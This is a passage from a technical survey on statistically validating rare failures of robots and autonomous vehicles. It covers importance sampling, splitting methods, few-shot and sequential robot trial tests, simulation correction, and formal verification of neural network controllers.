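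To check that the method was unbiased, the researchers compared its results with 234 million drives in natural simulated traffic. At the natural crash rate, those drives contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to rule out a large error in the overall crash rate, but it leaves very few crashes of each type to compare. Rare-event methods often have this problem, because the only direct way to check one is to run the long test it is meant to replace.

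### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods avoid choosing a proposal in advance. They treat a rare failure as the last of several less rare steps. For the arm, the steps could be ever smaller distances between the closing gripper and a hand:

$$p = P(\text{step 1}) \times P(\text{step 2} \mid \text{step 1}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{last step})$$

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six conditional probabilities of one in ten, each of which can be estimated with relatively few runs. The tester runs a batch of scenarios, sets a threshold that only the 10% closest to failure pass, generates a new batch from those, and repeats. In multilevel splitting, the tester often copies a run partway through and lets each copy continue with fresh random events. Subset simulation makes small random changes to the scenarios it keeps and rejects any change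 that moves a scenario back across the latest threshold. If all runs were independent, six batches of 5,400 would give a relative error of 10%. In practice, runs with the same ancestor resemble one another, so the tester needs more runs to reach that error.

Both methods depend on a good measure of closeness to failure. If the tester ranks picks by the distance between gripper and hand, the picks in which a heavy item flies out look safe, and the first stage discards them.

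Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. Let $d(x)$ be a safety margin, with failure at or below $\gamma$. At stage $k$, the method samples scenarios in proportion to:

$$P(x)\,e^{-\lambda_k \max(d(x)-\gamma,\,0)}$$

At the start, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and scenarios have their natural frequency. As $\lambda_k$ rises, safe scenarios become less likely and the sample moves towards failure. The method proposes new scenarios using the gradient of $d$ from the simulator, which gives the direction that reduces the margin fastest. To measure how much probability is lost between two stages, it compares both with an intermediate distribution, the bridge. A neural network reshapes the samples so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the comparison more accurate.

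For large samples, the average squared relative error is at most $2KD/N$, where $K$ is the number of stages, $N$ is the number of samples per stage, and $D$ measures how poorly neighbouring stages overlap, with 1 as the best value. If each stage reduces the probability tenfold, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ takes six stages and a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes nine. With $D = 2$, an error of about 10% takes 2,400 samples per stage for the 10⁻⁶ rate and 3,600 for the 10⁻⁹ rate. Plain sampling would need 1,000 times as many runs for the rarer failure as for the more common one. However, each sample in the staged method can take several simulator runs.

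Sinha and colleagues report that the method outperformed its competitors on problems including rocket design and a comparison of two learned navigation systems. The guarantee assumes that the random changes explore all the relevant scenarios at each stage. If two kinds of failure lie far apart and the samples reach only one of them, the estimate can again be too low without any warning.

### Surrogate models and a bound that allows for missed failures

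Many simulators are slow or provide no gradients. For these, testers can fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation, to a limited number of simulator runs. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (Shi and Holzapfel, 2020) used a surrogate to screen candidate scenarios at each stage of subset simulation, so the full aircraft model ran much less often.

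*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes fitting a surrogate model to a small number of runs of the real system and then applying importance sampling to the surrogate. Millions of samples then take very little compute, but they measure how often the surrogate fails rather than the real system, so the estimate is wrong if the surrogate is wrong about an untested region.

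It is safer to choose the tests with the surrogate and determine their outcomes with the full simulator. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this for a controller with a claimed safe set, meaning the starting conditions from which it should always meet its specification. Engineers usually calculate this set from a simplified model, so the controller may fail from some of those conditions in a more realistic simulator.

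The researchers use a Gaussian process as their surrogate, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty for every starting condition. They mostly choose tests near the predicted boundary between success and failure, especially where the model is uncertain, and occasionally choose one at random. They draw a simple shape around the predicted failures, sample evenly inside it, and combine these samples with natural sampling in a defensive mixture.

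They then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Let $\bar{Z}$ be the average weighted result, $\hat{V}$ its sample variance, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p \leq \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The second term shrinks when the surrogate finds the right region, because the weighted results then vary less. The third term does not depend on the results and accounts for failures that the sample missed. An important advantage over an ordinary error bar is that the bound stays valid even when the surrogate is poor, though it becomes looser.

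This protection requires many runs when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.15$, the third term is about $10/N$. Even with a perfect surrogate, the tester needs at least ten million runs to lower the bound to 10⁻⁶, while plain sampling needs only three million if none fails.

The method is more useful for estimating a failure rate precisely. To get a bound within 1% of the true failure rate $p$, it needs about $1{,}000/p$ runs at best, compared with about $27{,}000/p$ for plain sampling. For a bound within 10%, plain sampling needs less than three times as many runs as the method.

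Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control has to avoid hitting the car in front. They calculated the claimed safe set for braking at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The true failure rate was 0.845%, and the failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set. As the number of runs $N$ grew, the gap between the new upper bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for plain sampling.

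The second system was a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within a band of heights. After a million runs, at 99.9999% confidence, the new bound on the failure rate was 1.38% and the plain bound was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The new bound held even though the surrogate had missed some of the failures. But both systems fail about once in a hundred runs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works at the lower failure rates required to certify cars or aircraft.

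### The Michigan assessment of a driving system

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) combined chosen scenarios with importance sampling in a two-part test for outside assessors. They treat the car as a black box, so an assessor needs no access to its software. *Part II* (2026) applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

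The Behavioral Competency Test works like a driving licence test and covers 14 skills. For each skill, the researchers varied a few quantities, such as the distance and relative speed of a car that cuts in. They used recorded human driving to grade each case by how hard the tested car must brake. They left out trivial and impossible cases, sampled the hardest of the rest most densely, and ran each case three times. A car that collides in any run fails the skill.

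The researchers attach 95% confidence to a pass. This differs from ordinary statistical confidence because it assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The range of cases counted as similar is smaller where the test is harder. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that most open autopilots can fail an easier version of a situation they handle, which makes this assumption doubtful for the kind of system tested here.

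Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. In the first version of the study, by Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), who called this part the Driver Licensing Test, it also passed six. Only four were the same: following a car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, avoiding a stopped vehicle and obeying a traffic light. The table below shows the other ten skills. The 2025 column gives the share of cases with a collision, and the 2026 column gives the share of runs.

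| Situation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 30% | 0% (pass) |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 15% | 0% (pass) |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 100% | 71% |
| Other car turns left across the path | 37% | 56% |
| Tested car turns left | 0% (pass) | 3% |
| Other car turns right into the path | 54% | 3% |
| Tested car turns right | 30% | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | 79% |
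| Tested car enters a roundabout | 0% (pass) | 7% |
| Other car enters a roundabout | 74% | 46% |

The number of cases changed for some skills but not for others. Autoware was tested on entering a roundabout with 40 cases both times, but it passed in 2025 and failed in 2026. Whatever the reason, a certifier would need to know exactly which cases, software and set-up produced a verdict of "six out of 14" to interpret it.

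**The Driving Intelligence Test** measures the crash rate in simulated city traffic. At each moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle whose possible manoeuvres pose the greatest risk, given how likely people are to make them. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, leaves the other traffic unchanged, and uses weights to correct the measured crash rate. To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. Situations that are difficult only for a machine may therefore appear in the test no more often than in natural traffic.

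In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The software received the true positions of all objects instead of interpreting sensor data, so the figure excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a car this unsafe, because ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The method would matter for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need some ten million miles of ordinary simulation for the same precision.

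The test also exposed specific faults, which may be more useful to a developer than the crash rate. The car sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged into its path at a particular moment, and Autoware's developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. The car also stopped at a green light for another car that was facing a red one, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

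### Few-shot testing

Importance sampling still takes hundreds or thousands of runs, which may be more than an outside assessor can do for every car and every software update. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider what an assessor can do with five or ten runs. With so few tests, random selection can easily give a very inaccurate estimate, so they return to a small fixed set of scenarios, which they choose by calculation.

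Each scenario in the set represents all the possible scenarios that resemble it more than any other in the set. Its weight $w_i$ is their combined natural frequency, and the estimated failure rate is:

$$\tilde{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,f(x_i)$$

To choose the scenarios, the researchers start with a collection $M$ of surrogate models, which are simulated drivers meant to resemble the cars that may come up for testing. The true failure rate $p_m$ of each surrogate is known from simulation. A computer then searches for the set of scenarios that makes the largest estimation error across the collection as small as possible. If the tested car behaves like one of the surrogates, its own error can be no larger:

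$$|\tilde{p} - p| \leq \max_{m \in M} |\tilde{p}_m - p_m|$$

If the car behaves differently from every surrogate, the bound gains one term for how the difference affects the results of the chosen tests and another for how it affects the true failure rate. Li, Yang and colleagues try to limit the first term by allowing for large variations in outcome among similar scenarios. They acknowledge that no choice of scenarios can eliminate the second.

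They suggest adding random variation to the surrogates until the collection is wide enough to include the real car. This loosens the bound, because the same few scenarios must work for a wider range of drivers. The added variation is also unlikely to reproduce a fault like Autoware's in the roundabout, which came from an error in its planning software. Ten tests of the real car cannot rule out such a fault.

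Most of the information in a few-shot estimate therefore comes from the surrogates. Li, Yang and colleagues note that if the surrogate is an exact copy of the car, two well-chosen scenarios can be enough to give the correct failure rate. But the assessor could then have calculated the rate without testing the car. If a car passes all ten tests, its estimated failure rate is zero, so any allowance for undetected failures has to come from the error bound.

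In an experiment with cars cutting in, described by two variables, the method gave smaller and more consistent errors than the usual sampling methods. It is a sensible way to compare similar cars with limited testing resources. To certify a car, an assessor would need separate evidence that it resembles the surrogates, and new evidence after each major update.

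## Small series of physical trials

A trial on the real machine avoids both the simulation gap and the need for surrogate models. But every trial occupies a robot and a person, so researchers seldom run more than a few dozen. Most published work is on robot arms doing household tasks, where a failure usually means something like a dropped cup. Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from so few trials, but these mainly help decide which of two policies is better.

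### How researchers run the trials

In a typical trial, an operator lays out the objects, starts the policy, watches until the arm finishes or gets stuck, records the result and resets the scene. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the feasible number at 10 to 60 trials per setting, because resetting takes a lot of work and large policies run slowly.

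Many experiments are at the bottom of that range. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 with real-robot experiments, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials and the most common is 10.

The result also depends on how the operator scores a run. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute had a robot arm turn a mug the right way up. The real arm succeeded more often than its simulated copy, but the operator decided when to end a real run, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

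These runs were part of the team's 1,800 trials, which compared large behaviour models, which learn hundreds of tasks together, with policies that learn a single task from scratch. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. The operator did not know which policy was controlling the arm.

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes this kind of procedure in more detail. The operator sets up one starting layout, runs every policy from it in random order, and then moves on to the next layout. Changes in lighting, robot wear and lapses in the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally. If the operator tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, a difference in daylight could look like a difference in skill.

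For each run, the TRI operators recorded which intermediate steps the arm had completed, and the team checked how reliable these records were. The team also aimed to make the tasks difficult enough that about half the runs would succeed, because two policies that almost always succeed are hard to tell apart. The absolute success rates therefore reflect the difficulty the team chose, and a certifier can't use them to estimate performance in service.

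Even 50 trials per policy were often too few to show whether the large behaviour model or the single-task policy performed better. The large behaviour model had seen the tasks in training and was then trained further on each one. It clearly beat the single-task policy in two of three real-world tasks under normal conditions and two of five under altered ones. After the trials, the team found that it had scaled the training data incorrectly, which may have affected the model's performance before the extra training.

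### What a few dozen trials can establish

The zero-failure formula gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Robot time at five minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.7 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.2 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.3 hours |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 150 hours |
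| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

Most robots in these experiments do fail sometimes, which makes the estimates less precise. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and 100 trials still give about ten, according to *RoboLab* (2026). Comparing two policies is harder because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 356 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Abuelsamen points out that with 20 trials each, even a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

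Statisticians usually use the Clopper–Pearson formula to bound the success rate from trials that include both successes and failures. For 38 successes in 50 trials, it gives a success rate of at least 64.0% at 95% confidence. This bound is slightly too cautious because successes come in whole numbers, so the formula can't be right exactly 95% of the time and is instead right more often.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) removes the excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes and calculating the bound from the sum. The 38 successes then give a bound between 64.0% and 66.2%, depending on the random number. On average, no other valid method underestimates the true success rate by less.

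This works less well for records with no failures, which matter most in certification. After 20 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is below 10.9% for half of all random numbers, compared with 13.9% from the ordinary formula. But for one random number in 20, the limit is zero, however few trials the tester ran. That is consistent with 95% confidence, which allows one wrong answer in 20. Still, a certifier could hardly accept a lucky draw as evidence that a robot never fails, and should keep to the ordinary formula.

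Vincent and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for measurements such as force or distance. Suppose a tester records the peak gripper force in each of 50 runs. At 95% confidence, the true share of runs above any given force is at most the observed share plus about 17 percentage points, and this holds for all forces at once. If no run exceeded 50 newtons, up to 17% of future runs could still exceed it. A tester who chose the 50-newton limit beforehand and only counted violations could claim a bound of 5.8%, but would have no bound for 40 newtons.

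All these bounds apply only to the conditions the tester sampled. The researchers trained an arm to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when they added objects that weren't red, but in four when they added another red object, and the lower bound on its success rate fell to 3.5%.

### Stopping early

A tester who finds no clear winner after 20 trials of each policy will be tempted to run 20 more. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the tester has about a 14% chance of finding one at least once.

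STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials, one with each policy. The tester first chooses a maximum number of pairs and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 50 pairs and 5%. STEP divides the 5% evenly across the 50 pairs, so the allowed chance of a false result grows by 0.1 percentage points with each pair.

Before testing starts, a computer calculates how likely two equally good policies are to reach each possible score, such as nine successes to three. It then selects as many scores as the allowance permits, and the tester may stop on reaching any of them. The computer checks that the selected scores stay within the allowance at every success rate the two policies could share, so the tester doesn't need to know the true rates.

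The researchers tried STEP on a real robot arm that folds towels, comparing an early and a later version of a policy from the same training run. Over 50 trials each, the early version succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%, although the later version's error on recorded actions was only 16% lower. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each version to detect the improvement, depending on the maximum number of trials the researchers had set. In a cleaning task, one policy succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP detected the difference after 8 to 13 trials with each.

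STEP saved no trials when two policies had similar success rates. In two comparisons on placing a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%. STEP reached no decision in either case after 100 trials of each policy, though an ordinary tester might have reported that one policy was better.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It still assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of interest. The towel trials used five starting positions, ten times each, so they provide much weaker evidence about other positions than about those five.

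### Credit for partial progress

Pass-or-fail scoring treats an arm that drops the last of six items the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed.

N-SCORE works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

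$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,[1 + \xi_n(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, and $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which the method sets before the scores are known. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when $X$ reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

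Suppose the new policy always completes 80% of a task and the old one 30%. With bets of 0.5, $X$ grows by a quarter after each pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs. Under pass-or-fail scoring, both policies would always score zero, so $X$ would never change.

Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the results of the TRI team's experiments to see how many runs each method would have needed:

| | All planned runs | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial progress |
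|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on real arms | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The reported 70% saving over fixed batches comes from simulation. On real arms, N-SCORE saved about 43%, and a rival method that also accepts partial scores saved slightly more. These percentages also depend on the size of the original batches, which was somewhat arbitrary. The benefit could still be large on an individual task. When the arms cut an apple, partial scores separated the policies after 29 trials each, while pass-or-fail scores had not done so after 50.

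Partial scores also change the claim that the trials can support. N-SCORE compares average progress, and a policy with better average progress can still fail more often. Safety measurements would have the same problem, since a policy that uses less force on average may still have more dangerous peaks.

Comparing more than two policies requires more trials. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and if the tester divides a 5% chance of error equally among them, each comparison is allowed only about 0.1% and needs much stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that transfers the error allowance from decided comparisons to undecided ones and runs more trials where they are most useful. It needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. The tester can use simulation to predict which comparisons will be easy, and a wrong prediction requires extra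 trials but doesn't make the ranking less reliable.

### SureSim

Simulation can also contribute directly to an estimate. In their work on imperfect simulators, Badithela and colleagues propose SureSim, which uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. It applies prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method for combining a few measured outcomes with many predictions, in five steps:

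1. Draw a large number of scenes at random from the conditions of use, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every simulated scene and average the scores.
3. Choose $n$ of the scenes at random and run the real robot in those as well.
4. For each of the $n$ scenes, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction, or rectifier.
5. Add the correction to the simulated average and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

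If $Y_i$ is the real score in scene $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated score, and $N$ is the number of scenes with no real trial, the estimate is:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}}$$

Suppose an arm averages 0.70 in 60 real scenes and 0.60 in the simulated copies of those scenes. The correction is +0.10. If the average over all 760 simulated scenes is 0.58, the estimate is 0.68. The estimate is below 0.70 because the 60 scenes were slightly easier than usual, which the tester could only learn by simulating the other 700.

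The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the simulated scores cancel out. The interval is valid for small samples and requires only that the scores have fixed upper and lower limits. But a bad simulator can make the interval wider. With a very large number of simulated scenes, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, so simulation helps only if:

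$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - f) < \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The difference between real and simulated scores must vary less from scene to scene than the real scores do. A simulator that always scores 0.2 too low meets this condition because the correction removes a constant error, but one that is right on average and wrong about individual scenes can fail it. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the condition requires a correlation above 0.5.

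The researchers tested SureSim on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and took further simulated objects from a public collection. To reduce random variation, they ran each simulated trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores. They tested one policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, on the other objects. The second, π₀, had learned to put seven kinds of object in a box.

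Each analysis used 60 pairs of real and simulated results and 90% confidence:

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the interval's average width from 0.187 to 0.16. Further simulations help little once most of the uncertainty comes from the correction.

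SureSim failed without π₀'s fourth starting position. That position was difficult both in reality and in simulation, so it probably accounted for much of the correlation between real and simulated scores. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which trials would go wrong, and the differences between the two scores varied more than the real scores did. A certifier therefore can't assume a simulator that helped in one test will help in a slightly different one, even with the same robot and policy.

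The guarantee also requires the real and extra simulated scenes to come from the same distribution. The researchers removed simulated objects with no counterpart in the real set, but objects from a public collection can only approximate a random sample of what a robot will handle. They acknowledge that there is no collection of thousands of real objects with matching models.

### From task success to a safety threshold

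These methods were designed for success rates at which differences of several percentage points matter. After 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 580 times the manipulation threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item. Even after 1,800 failure-free trials of a single policy, it could be as high as about 17 times the threshold.

Stopping early can't close this gap, because any rule that accepts an arm after fewer than about 30,000 clean items will accept unsafe arms too often. Early stopping is more useful for rejection. An arm that fails on average once in 200 items has a 95% chance of failing within the first 600, and the certifier can end the test at the first failure.

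SureSim also becomes less useful as failures become rarer. With pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the real results roughly equals the failure rate, and the variance of the difference between real and simulated results roughly equals the share of scenes in which the simulator gets the result wrong. Simulation can therefore save real trials only if the simulator is wrong less often than the robot fails. For a robot at the manipulation threshold, the simulator would have to be right in more than 9,999 of every 10,000 scenes.

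Automation is more promising for ordinary failures. Abuelsamen reports that AutoEval, a system that resets scenes and scores runs automatically, completed about 850 real runs in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, one arm could complete about 30,000 runs in five weeks. But AutoEval uses learned models to classify outcomes, and these need testing too. If they miss half the failures, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated limit.

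Task success does not measure safety, however many trials are run, because an unsafe run can still complete the task, as many did in Tian and colleagues' simulated tests. A certifier needs a separate record of events such as collisions and excessive force, which the testers must define in writing before the first trial.

A small series is most useful when the tester stages a hazard. If a worker's hand is in the bin in one of every 100,000 picks, the tester can put a dummy hand there in every trial. If the gripper never closes on the dummy in 50 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of its closing on a hand is at most 5.8%, and so that the rate of crushed hands is at most 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per pick. To lower that bound to one in 100 million picks, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours at five minutes each, instead of 300 million ordinary picks.

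This is importance sampling on real hardware, and it has the same weaknesses as in simulation. The dummy must also look and move enough like a hand for the policy to react to it as it would to a real one.

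## Mathematical proof and certified safety monitors

Real and simulated trials can only sample the situations a machine will meet. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that a property holds in every situation in a mathematical model, including those too rare to appear in trials. They can already prove useful properties of small components with simple physics, but far less about a learned policy that works from camera images.

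### What a proof needs

A proof needs a model of the system, a property to establish, and a set of conditions under which it should hold. For example, the property might be that the picking arm's gripper never exceeds its 50-newton limit. Suppose the motor can raise the force by at most 400 newtons per second, and the force sensor is accurate to within 2 newtons. A simple circuit reads the sensor every 10 milliseconds and, if the reading is above 35 newtons, stops the motor within another 20 milliseconds.

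The true force can therefore reach 37 newtons without triggering the circuit, and can then rise for at most 30 milliseconds. The highest possible force is:

$$37 + 400 \times 0.03 = 49 \text{ newtons}$$

This proves the property for every item in the bin and every command the policy could give, which no number of failure-free picks could do.

The proof no longer applies if one of its conditions fails, for example if a technician fits a faster motor or the sensor sticks at 20 newtons. Engineers still have to check the motor and the sensor by measurement, but this is much easier than testing the whole arm on everything it might pick up.

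### Proofs about neural networks

Proving something about a learned network takes software. In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs with different weights and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose a toy network with two such units takes a car's distance $x$ from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1 metres, and calculates how strongly to correct the steering:

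$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to bound each term separately. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so this shows only that $y$ is between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. If the engineer instead splits the problem at $x = 0$, one term is zero in each half, so $y$ is at most 1 and the property holds.

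Verification tools automate this by calculating bounds, splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and continuing until they have either proved every piece or found an input that violates the property. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

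They nevertheless verified networks of this size, taken from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network took in five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and selected one of five pieces of advice, such as to turn or to stay on course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

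Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, so many units never need splitting. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

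These proofs concern the advice at a single moment. They don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow it, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond and on the network's later advice.

### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Reachability analysis checks the closed loop. It starts from a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates a set that contains every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats the calculation. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for all the steps calculated.

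Suppose a car starts within 30 centimetres of the centre of its lane. At each step, the steering removes a fifth of the offset, while wind and bumps move the car by at most 2 centimetres in either direction. The offset is at most 0.8 × 30 + 2 = 26 centimetres after one step and 22.8 after two, and this bound keeps falling towards 10. The car can therefore never get 50 centimetres from the centre, where it would cross the line.

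A cruder calculation fails to prove this. If the software bounds the offset and the steering correction separately, it ignores that the correction always opposes the offset, and must allow for a 30-centimetre offset and a 6-centimetre correction in the same direction. Its bound on the offset grows to 38 centimetres after one step, 47.6 after two and 59 after three, so it can't rule out a lane departure that is actually impossible. Such overcautious bounds are a common reason why verification fails on safe machines.

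A barrier function can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the machine step by step. It is a quantity that is never negative while the machine is safe, and that the controls can always keep from becoming negative. For a car at speed $v$, with a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead and brakes that can slow it by up to $a$, a suitable choice is:

$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is the distance that would be left over after full braking. If the car brakes at rate $u$, then $B$ changes at the rate:

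$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -v + \frac{vu}{a} = v\left(\frac{u}{a} - 1\right)$$

Under full braking, $u = a$ and $B$ stays constant, so a car that starts with $B \ge 0$ can always avoid the obstacle.

The same function can limit a learned policy without taking over. An engineer might require that $B$ shrink no faster than its current value per second. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s², $B$ is 11.25 metres and the rule requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². At 40 metres, the rule requires no braking.

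Finding a barrier function for a more complicated machine is hard. Some researchers train a second neural network to act as one, then use a verification tool to check it over the whole range of states. The training can be fallible because the check doesn't depend on it.

### Guarantees from sampling

When a system is too complicated for these methods, engineers can use statistical model checking. They write a property in a formal logic, run many random simulations, and use a program to check whether each run satisfies it. For the picking arm, the property might be that whenever a hand enters the bin, the gripper stops within 0.2 seconds and stays still until the hand leaves.

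The sequential probability ratio test, a standard method from the 1940s, gives the tester a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an arm that violates the property in at most 0.1% of runs from one that does so in at least 1%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. The tester can accept the arm after 326 runs without a violation. Each violation adds about 254 runs to that requirement, and two violations in the first 180 runs are enough to reject the arm.

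These numbers would be the same for a much more complicated arm. But the result is still an estimate from simulated runs, which differ from real ones, and demonstrating a very low failure rate still takes a very large number of runs.

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the answer the network gives most often. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

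If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$, which must exceed one half, the answer cannot change as long as the size of the alteration is below:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guarantee covers alterations of size up to 0.58. The software can only estimate $p$ from samples, so it uses a lower confidence bound on $p$. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits $R$ to 0.95.

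Smoothing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. Cohen and colleagues obtained correct answers with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An alteration of size 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, changes each value by about a third of a level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The guarantee therefore offers some protection against deliberate tampering, but hardly any against a change of lighting or a camera knocked sideways.

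### What the tools could verify in 2026

A yearly competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner, et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen, et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

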